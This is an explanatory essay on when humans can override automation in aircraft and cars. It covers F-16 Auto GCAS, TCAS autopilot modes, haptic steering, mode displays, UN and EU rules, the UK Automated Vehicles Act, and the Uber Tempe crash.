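In a 30-degree dive at 180 metres per second, a 2.5 g pull-up takes about 295 metres of height and a 3.5 g pull-up about 177 metres. Exceeding the 2.5 g limit saves the aircraft only if it has between 177 and 295 metres left. The aircraft loses 90 metres every second, so a pilot who hesitates for 1.3 seconds for fear of breaking the wings loses the whole advantage of the harder pull-up. Hard limits look better on these figures if they make pilots pull up sooner, but the calculation assumes that the computers have correct data.

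In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao, and the stall protection lowered the nose even though the aircraft was not close to stalling. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent, and they eventually had to switch off an air data unit to disable the protection. A hard limit is useful when the pilot's command is a mistake, but it can block a correct command when the sensors or software are wrong. A soft limit avoids that problem, but a confused pilot can push through it.

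Better sensors would not remove the problem completely, because a limit has to act before the aircraft reaches the danger. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no braking can save it. To prevent the collision, the software must keep the car within this limit at all times:

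speed² ≤ 2 × maximum deceleration × distance to the wall

Every hard limit of this kind depends on a forecast, and forecasts can be wrong, as the A320's was at Bilbao in 2001.

Some newer designs change the pilot's command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching to a fixed recovery manoeuvre. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies one such method to an F-16 test jet. The corrections are smoother, but a pilot may find it harder to notice a small one and to understand why the aircraft is not quite following the stick.

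Accident totals for Airbus and Boeing cannot settle the argument, because the two fleets also differ in age, routes, crews and many other features.

### Letting the autopilot obey TCAS

Some automation acts by itself unless the pilot intervenes, rather than only limiting the pilot's commands. On Airbus aircraft with the AP/FD TCAS function, a resolution advisory switches the autopilot to a mode that flies the ordered vertical speed. If the pilot is flying by hand, guidance bars on the main display show how to follow the order. The pilot can interrupt the automatic manoeuvre by pressing the disconnect button on the sidestick.

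Airbus presents the function as a remedy for pilots' poor compliance with advisories. Airbus pairs it with TCAS Alert Prevention, which is meant to reduce the number of advisories in crowded airspace. When TCAS warns of nearby traffic, Alert Prevention makes the aircraft approach its assigned altitude more gently, so TCAS is less likely to order it to level off.

A faster response accounts for only part of the benefit. If the autopilot starts four seconds sooner than TCAS designers assumed a pilot would, a level aircraft gains only another 100 feet at the usual 25 feet per second. The function matters more for crews who would otherwise have responded weakly or not at all.

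The autopilot may also follow an order that the pilot has good reason to reject, such as high ground that TCAS does not take into account. A crew surprised by the manoeuvre could disconnect the autopilot and obey a controller instead, which would recreate the conflict at Überlingen. Comparing radar records of aircraft with and without the function would show how often it improves the response.

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

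The US Air Force has more experience with automatic intervention. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at more than 8 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

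Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain how the system works. It repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings level and made a 5 g pull-up immediately.
2. It uses satellite navigation and a stored terrain map to find the highest ground ahead. The search area widens towards the inside of a turn.
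3. It compares the predicted path with that ground, including a safety margin.
4. If the two touch, it flies the recovery, and it returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

The mid-1980s version used a radar altimeter that measured only the height above the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. A stored map, added in 1992, solved this problem.

The Air Force had tried warnings first. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds during normal low flying, and according to Griffin and colleagues, pilots learned to ignore it. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. An automatic system can wait to act until it is too late for a warning to help, and by then an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already.

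In a 1995 study, researchers measured how late an automatic system should wait before pulling an aircraft out of a dive. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rated their timing and anxiety. The researchers concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could avoid the ground. In a dive that loses 100 metres a second, the aircraft descends 150 metres in that time.

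### Who can stop it, and when

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, avoid interfering with the mission, and prevent collisions. It therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when something it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order, which puts its main purpose last, was critical to the system's acceptance.

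The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or switch the system off. The pilot can also choose between a normal setting and one with smaller safety margins for very low flying. The system has to recover the aircraft by default because an unconscious pilot cannot use any of these controls. A conscious but disoriented pilot could still interrupt a necessary recovery. The system helps when nobody is flying the aircraft, which is the most dangerous kind of missed handover, but it can also make an unwanted manoeuvre close to the ground.

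### Saves and nuisance activations

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*. If those tests were representative and independent, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560. The testers provoked these recoveries, so the figure does not measure how often the system would activate falsely in ordinary flying.

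The number of saves has grown steadily since the F-16 fleet began using the system in autumn 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports the latest total, 12 aircraft and at least 13 pilots, from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. The Air Force had predicted that the system would save ten lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s.

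These counts come from the manufacturer and its customer, but the best-documented cases are convincing because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without help. Popular Science describes two such saves over Nevada, about six months apart.

The published count of saves does not give a rate. Pete Mapes, the Air Force doctor whose research helped revive the project in 2003, complained of the same weakness in an earlier accident study, which he said was unusable because it "did not have denominators". A full assessment would also need the number of flying hours, false activations, crashes of equipped aircraft, and flights on which the pilot had switched the system off.

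Claims about the system's effectiveness also depend on which accidents people include. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain, while Griffin and colleagues report that it would have prevented all past accidents of this type in which the landing gear was up. The system does not operate during landings, which may explain part of the difference.

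False activations could undo the benefit. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Edwards Air Force Base, where the testing took place, says engineers have adjusted the predicted paths and safety margins since 2010 to make nuisance activations less likely. Researchers are still studying nuisance-free designs. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) argues that engineers first need to define "nuisance-free" precisely.

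For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked its familiar recovery manoeuvre and the two arrowheads on the head-up display that move towards each other as a recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than before, treating a safety system as a combat aid. The interviews covered pilots' opinions of the system, so they cannot show whether any pilot has done this.

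More air forces are adopting Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will fit it to two of its jet types, and Israel plans to install it on F-16s. Taiwan expects to equip all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028, according to the Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). The loss of a Taiwanese F-16V in January 2026 increased the pressure to install it quickly. The air force has said a computer failure could have caused that crash. If so, Auto GCAS might not have helped, because it does not act when a system it relies on has failed.

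Airliner designers could not simply copy the F-16's system. By the formula for a pull-up, an aircraft limited to 2.5 g loses about 2.7 times as much height as one pulling 5 g from the same dive. The automation would have to act earlier, when an alert crew might still be about to act, so nuisance activations would be harder to avoid.

### Steering wheels that push back

Hard limits and automatic recoveries transfer authority at a particular moment. In shared control, the human and the automation both act on the same wheel or stick all the time. A motor turns the wheel towards the automation's target, and the driver can feel the push and either go along with it or resist. In a simple version, the motor behaves like a spring:

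motor torque = K × (target angle − actual angle)

K is the stiffness. If the resistance of the tyres is ignored, a driver who wants to hold the wheel at a different angle must supply a torque equal and opposite to the automation's. Suppose the automation's target is 5 degrees left, the driver wants 10 degrees right, and K is 0.2 newton-metres per degree. The driver has to hold 15 × 0.2 = 3 newton-metres, which at the rim of an ordinary wheel feels like the weight of about 1.6 kilograms. Doubling K doubles this torque. If K is very low, the driver may not notice the advice, and if it is very high and the motor is strong enough, the soft limit becomes a hard one.

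In a study published in 2005, Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie tested this kind of wheel with 11 people in a driving simulator. Guidance improved lane-following by at least 30 percent. In one experiment it also reduced the need to look at the road by 29 percent, and in another it shortened reactions to a sound by 18 milliseconds. The last effect was statistically clear but tiny, since a car at 100 km/h travels only half a metre in that time.

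The guidance in those experiments was meant to help drivers follow the lane. In a simulator experiment published in 2015, Sebastiaan Petermeijer, David Abbink and Joost de Winter also examined the drawbacks of such guidance. Thirty-two people drove without guidance, with continuous guidance at two strengths, and with two versions that intervened only when the car was more than half a metre off course. All four kinds of guidance prevented large errors, and the continuous kinds kept the car closest to the centre of the lane.

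Continuous guidance also made the drivers' torque more variable, a sign that they were sometimes working against it. When the researchers switched the guidance off without warning, drivers who had used continuous guidance steered worse for a short time, but those who had used occasional guidance did not. Bainbridge's concern about fading skills normally involves months or years, but these drivers had adapted to the guidance within a single drive.

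Shared control is useful when the machine does something the operator did not ask for, because the operator feels the action as it begins and can resist without finding a button. It is less useful when both the operator and the machine are wrong. A driver may also give in to a mistaken push from the system, or be unable to tell it from the effect of wind or a rut in the road. Some Tesla owners report that a slightly strong nudge disengages the steering, so a design that relies on drivers pushing back must make clear whether pushing also switches the automation off.

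The same principle could help two pilots who disagree. An A320's two sidesticks move independently, so neither pilot feels what the other is doing. On some newer business jets, motors link the two sticks electronically, so pulling one moves the other.

### Making a mode change visible

An operator with both hands on the controls can feel some disagreements with the automation, but a mode change may produce no force. To find out whether the automation is controlling the airspeed, a Boeing 777 pilot may have to read and interpret the autothrottle label, read the pitch label and check that the autopilot is on. Some autothrottle labels show that the system is engaged even though it is not holding a speed.

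One simulator experiment added a green border around each value that the automation was controlling. If the airspeed had no border, the automation was not controlling it. Twenty people, 12 of them qualified pilots, watched five flight situations with both the old display and the new one. With the borders, their glances were shorter and they reported a lower workload. Their pupil size, which may also indicate workload, was slightly smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant.

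The experiment measured glances and workload, so it does not show whether the display reduces missed mode changes or mistaken actions. Participants had to call out changes in the mode labels but did not have to understand them. Shorter glances may mean that the display is clearer or that people take less information from it. The borders also show which values the automation controls, but not whether its targets are sensible. At Strasbourg, a green border would have correctly shown that the automation was controlling the vertical speed, but would not have warned the crew that the target was wrong.

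Mark Nikolic and Nadine Sarter provided better evidence on detection in 2001, when they compared ordinary mode labels with two displays that pilots could notice out of the corner of the eye. With either new display, pilots detected more uncommanded mode changes and responded faster, without doing worse on their other visual tasks. In an earlier simulator study, Aaron Sklar and Sarter found similar benefits from vibration. Such displays should be more helpful to pilots who never look at the labels than to those who look and misunderstand them.

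Few of these designs have been tested for long in ordinary use. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed 103 papers and found only one long-term study in natural conditions, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. Most of the others used simulators or laboratories. Designers most commonly displayed the mode as words on a screen, but they did not agree on which words to use. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues also found that extra information easily overloads people, and they consider displays that predict the machine's behaviour more promising.

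Mode displays will have to show more if automation begins to adjust its own role. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), describes systems that would take over more tasks when sensors indicate that the pilot is overloaded. Such a system could help a pilot who is too busy to ask, but it would also change modes without a command when the pilot is busiest. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend that the system clearly signal when and why control is shifting between pilot and automation.

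### Telling operators what comes next, and why

A display can warn drivers that they may soon need to take over. In an experiment published in 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers supervise an automated car in simulated snow. Some saw a continuous indication of how well the car could drive itself. These drivers trusted the car less than the others did and took over faster when they had to, although they also spent more time looking away from the road. The display apparently helped them choose when to pay attention, but it would falsely reassure them if the automation failed without detecting the problem.

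Explanations can also help or hinder drivers, depending on their content. In a 2015 study, Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages in a simulated car that braked by itself. Drivers performed poorly when the message described only the action, such as "The car is braking". They preferred a message that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with it. Giving both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, so a designer who relied on drivers' preferences would have chosen a less safe message.

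Operators may believe a wrong recommendation more readily if it comes with a good explanation. Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested this risk in 2016 with people who directed several uncrewed vehicles. A software assistant recommended plans, and its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. Operators chose better when they saw more of the assistant's reasoning and uncertainty. They also trusted it more, and their workload and response times did not increase. In that experiment, the added transparency did not make operators more likely to accept bad advice. However, they had outside information that could reveal the errors, while the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado mostly lacked such information.

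These displays are more important when ships are supervised from shore, because the supervisor cannot look out of the bridge window or feel the ship turn. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) examined 100 studies and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They propose displays that mark collision risks on the chart, show which navigation rule led to the ship's choice, and adjust the amount of detail to an estimate of the supervisor's workload.

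Software that adjusts how much information it shows according to the supervisor's estimated workload needs testing with experienced supervisors. If it underestimates the workload, it adds clutter in an emergency. If it overestimates the workload, it may hide the one fact that would reveal the ship's mistake. Like a driverless car's remote assistant, the supervisor also relies on the vehicle's own sensors, so a clear explanation may accurately report what the system detected but still be wrong about the ship's surroundings.

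General design guides also lack tests of whether operators perform better with the displays they recommend. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) recommend showing current data alongside past values and expected future ones. They revised their 14 guidelines after two groups of practitioners had used them to assess technologies, which showed only whether designers could apply the guidelines.

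### Training with unpredictable faults

No display will explain every surprise, so airlines also train pilots to cope with unexpected faults. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested one training method with twenty pilots, who practised handling control problems in a simulator of an unfamiliar aircraft. Half met the faults in a varied and unpredictable order, while the other half practised the same faults predictably. All twenty then faced a surprise in which they had to apply what they had learned.

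The pilots whose training had been unpredictable took longer to identify faults during practice, but understood and handled the surprise better. The two groups did not differ significantly in control tests, which makes it less likely that one simply had better pilots. An airline that judged the training by performance in practice would have picked the less effective method. The experiment had only ten pilots in each group and tested them soon after training, so it does not show how large the benefit is or how long it lasts.

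Training with unpredictable scenarios should help when the machine does something the operator did not ask for or hands over control without warning, because the operator must then work out what is happening. It may be less suitable for orders that pilots must obey within seconds, such as those from TCAS, because too much variety could encourage pilots to analyse the order instead of responding immediately as practised.

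### The Reset Method

Some airlines also teach a short mental routine for recovering from startle and surprise. *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots who used one such routine, the Reset Method, in their normal work. They felt that it prepared them mentally and reduced stress. They applied some steps more than others, and some found the method hard to fit into existing procedures for an aircraft upset or an emergency landing. One reason they gave for skipping it was an urge to act quickly.

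These are all pilots' own impressions. A pilot who feels calmer may make better decisions, or may only feel more confident about the same ones, and a survey of users has no comparison group. Simulator tests can measure whether decisions improve. In a 2020 experiment on a similar four-step routine, Landman and colleagues found that trained pilots made better decisions than a control group but did worse on their immediate responses. The pilots rated the routine as useful, so their opinions alone would not have shown this drawback.

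The survey describes a "startle paradox", in which such routines are hardest to use when they would help most. It recommends shortening them and practising them in the riskiest situations. The 2020 result suggests that a pilot whose aircraft is stalling or who has just received a resolution advisory should first make the practised response, then use the routine once the aircraft is under control.

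## Legal requirements for an override and responsibility for its failure

Carmakers in Europe, Japan and many other markets must design their overrides to follow rules agreed at the United Nations. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems that can drive at up to 130 km/h on motorway-type roads. It specifies what each of the driver's controls must do while the system is driving.

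### What the driver can override

| Driver's action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steering, beyond a threshold of force and duration | Overrides the automatic steering and, if the driver is holding the wheel, switches the system off |
| Braking harder than the system | Overrides the speed control and triggers a takeover request. It also switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Accelerating | May override the speed control, with the same further effects as braking |
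| Using the turn signal | Triggers a takeover request |
| Pressing the off switch | Switches the system off, provided the driver has control of the steering |

A driver who brakes without touching the wheel therefore slows the car but does not turn off the automated steering. Drivers used to ordinary cruise control, which switches off at a touch of the brake, could make the less dangerous mode error of thinking the whole system was off.

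The off switch must stay visible and be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. Once the system is off, the car must not switch to a more limited mode that still steers or controls the speed. This rule removes one common source of confusion about who is driving.

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules allow exceptions. The car may weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. It may delay switching the system off during an emergency manoeuvre, and after a severe failure it may treat overrides differently, in ways the manufacturer must declare and examiners must assess.

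The first exception is a hard limit that depends on what the sensors detect. It could save a driver who swerves towards a car in the blind spot. But if the driver swerves to avoid a child the sensors have missed, the system might block the swerve to protect the car in the next lane.

### If nobody answers a takeover request

A takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", follows a fixed sequence:

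1. The car shows a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and shuts off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens.
2. It keeps driving. Within four seconds it must make the warning stronger and add a vibration or another signal the driver can feel.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins an automatic stop, no sooner than ten seconds after the request started. It turns on the hazard lights and normally aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in its lane, or somewhere safer if it can change lanes.
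4. The system switches off. The car stays where it is until somebody drives it, and the system will not work again until the next engine start.

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds. Stopping takes a further:

braking distance = 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the takeover request early enough to stop in time if nobody responds. At a steady 130 km/h, that means issuing it at least 524 metres before the event.

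The driver may get less than ten seconds' warning of a danger. If something unexpected happens, the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, which may be only four seconds away. The car must then do the emergency braking itself. After a severe failure, it may also begin the automatic stop immediately.

The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also detect at least two signs of alertness, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it detects fewer, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues the request. Including the ten-second wait that follows, a car could travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at top speed, between the driver's last signs of alertness and the start of the automatic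 stop.

Regulators are still amending these rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a July 2026 proposal from carmakers and suppliers on how national approval authorities should consult one another. A working party has since approved the proposal with changes.

### The newer UN rules

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows some of these systems to start manoeuvres themselves, but they only assist the driver, who remains responsible. Drivers may therefore have to notice and stop a manoeuvre they did not request.

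A broader regulation, No. 185, covers automated driving systems that perform the whole driving task, with or without a person ready to take over. The UN's vehicle forum approved it in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The forum also approved a parallel text for countries outside that system, including the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, describes this version as a template that each country can choose whether to adopt.

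According to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* regulation, the new regulation relies less on fixed tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use and a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is safe enough. The standard of safety is that of a competent and careful human driver.

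The draft dropped the ten-second minimum for takeover requests and left manufacturers to justify their own figure. A flexible rule could be better, because ten seconds may be more than a driver needs in a traffic jam and too little at 130 km/h. But it will protect drivers only if examiners are willing to reject weak evidence, and most of the available evidence comes from simulators and test tracks.

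The drafts also treat overrides differently. Inside Global Tech lists disabling the manual controls while the system is driving as one possible safeguard against misuse. This would keep a drunk passenger from grabbing the wheel, but it would also prevent a sober passenger from responding to something the sensors had missed.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since some drivers on the Swedish test track hit an obstacle after being trained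 on what the car would not detect.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to most vehicles and aircraft. Products covered by the laws in Section A of the Act's first annex must meet the Act's requirements as well as their own safety laws. Section B covers cars, trains, marine equipment and parts of civil aviation, which already have their own approval systems. For these, the European Commission must take the oversight requirements into account when it writes new technical rules on AI used as a safety component. A carmaker therefore follows sector law, such as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which predates the AI Act and covers the approval of fully automated vehicles.

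Article 14 will apply directly to some transport systems. Pleasure boats and cableways are in Section A, and the Act separately classifies AI safety components for managing road traffic as high-risk.

None of these duties applies yet, because a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include traffic management, and 2 August 2028 for AI in Section A products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules.

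The amendment may leave fewer systems in the high-risk category. Under the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, automation or assisting the user do not count. Classification therefore depends a good deal on how the provider describes the product, but a feature sold as a convenience can still distract or mislead an operator.

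### Protection from prosecution in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out when the person at the wheel is no longer criminally responsible for the driving. A "user-in-charge" is someone who sits in position to take control while an authorised system drives. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, this person must be awake, sober and licensed but may look away from the road. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives.

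| Situation | Is the person protected? |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | Yes |
| The person takes over, but the car's earlier action leads to an offence anyway | Yes, if they then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could |
| The person ignores a takeover request and the time allowed runs out | No |
| The time runs out, and the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response | Yes |
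| The person tampered with the car to use the system where it is not authorised | No |

The protection covers offences arising from how the car is driven, but not unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the person chose to leave the car. A separate 2018 law covers compensation for victims and makes the insurer pay first.

The burden of proof may matter as much as the protection itself. A defendant must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time for taking over had not run out. The evidence will often be in the car's records. A defendant who argues that the car failed to deal with the lack of response only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove the argument beyond reasonable doubt.

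The Act does not fix how long a driver gets to take over. The Department for Transport describes ten seconds as a "de facto international benchmark" and has asked for evidence on whether to set a minimum. No driver can use the protection yet, because the car must first be authorised. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts the start of the authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services took effect in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.

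### Ten seconds of meaningful human control

These laws assign responsibility, but they don't settle whether the assignment is fair. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "meaningful human control" for control in which a person has the information, time, ability and authority to change the outcome, so that holding the person responsible is fair. The phrase became common in debates about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning in a 2018 paper, building on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They set two conditions:

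- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A driver may be reading on the car's screen when a takeover request appears. Whether the car meets the tracking condition does not depend on how fast the driver reacts. If the car keeps its distance from other traffic during the ten seconds and then stops safely, it is responding to the reasons the driver and other road users have for wanting to avoid a crash. It fails the condition if it stops in a live lane just beyond a blind bend without accounting for traffic behind.

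The tracing condition is harder for the driver to satisfy. Most drivers can take the wheel within ten seconds, but those in the Gothenburg study needed about 15 to return to watching the road as usual. A driver who takes over after five seconds and crashes three seconds later may have accepted control without yet knowing the reason for the takeover request. During those seconds, the engineers and managers who chose the time limit probably meet the tracing condition best. The British rule on careful and competent driving could lead to a similar result if courts judge drivers by what they could have understood in the time they had.

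On this account, an override is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. A car without a steering wheel could be under its designers' control, while a driver with a working off switch might understand too little to control the car meaningfully. That seems right, but a large company could then claim on paper to meet the tracing condition even if each engineer understands only one component and nobody understands the whole system. The theory also sets no minimum time for a driver to take over, so regulators still need experiments to set one.

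### Who took the blame in Tempe

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447.

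On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel. According to the NTSB, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. It could not classify someone crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian.

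The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before taking emergency action, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to intervene. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

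Vasquez had been looking at her phone during the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

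The criminal outcome fits Elish's argument, though not perfectly, because Vasquez had some control. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But her inattention was predictable, given what Bainbridge and others had long known about people who watch reliable machines. A court can fairly hold a driver responsible for using a phone while also asking why the company's safety plan depended on one person staying alert.

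Blame sometimes falls on the company that built or runs the vehicle rather than on the human operator. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators and the public focused heavily on Boeing. When a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, there was no driver to blame, and California suspended the company's permits.

### When oversight excuses a bad system

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. It also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to a human who is supposed to catch the errors. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public has a say in whether to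 approve it.

Green wrote about government decisions, such as those based on risk scores for criminal defendants, and the argument applies unevenly to transport. It is a serious objection to supervised driving systems, whose safety depends on a driver noticing silent failures. It is weaker against UN Regulation 157, which requires the car to stop itself when nobody responds and so does not rely entirely on human vigilance. The safety case under the new UN regulation provides some of the evidence Green asks for, but the manufacturer produces it and an approval authority, not the public, reviews it.

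### The case for keeping a person in charge

Neither argument justifies removing the override. Elish objects to how blame is assigned, and Green objects to what oversight is used to justify, but a person on board may still be the only one who can see that the machine is wrong. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight landed safely because they could cut off the trim motor, even though they did not know what was driving it. Removing such a control would leave the decision to designers who had to make it years earlier, without knowing the circumstances.

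Giving one person final authority makes it clear who must decide and act. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation, and let the pilot break other rules as far as an emergency requires. This authority has agreed limits, such as the duty to follow orders from the collision avoidance system (TCAS) in most circumstances.

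The argument for an override is weaker when the person, rather than the system, is likely to be wrong. The Colgan captain was able to overpower the stick pusher, and he kept the aircraft in a stall by doing so. The exception for imminent collisions in UN Regulation 157 addresses a similar danger. The regulation would be safer if it also required carmakers to report how often their systems suppress a driver's input and how often the driver was right.

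Lawmakers can also give someone the power to intervene without making that person responsible for everything the machine does. The British Act does this by letting the user-in-charge take control at any moment while the company remains responsible for the automated driving. A driver who fears prosecution for every failure may take over too often or refuse to use the system. The Act still requires the user-in-charge to stay awake, because a driver who is never responsible has less reason to do so.
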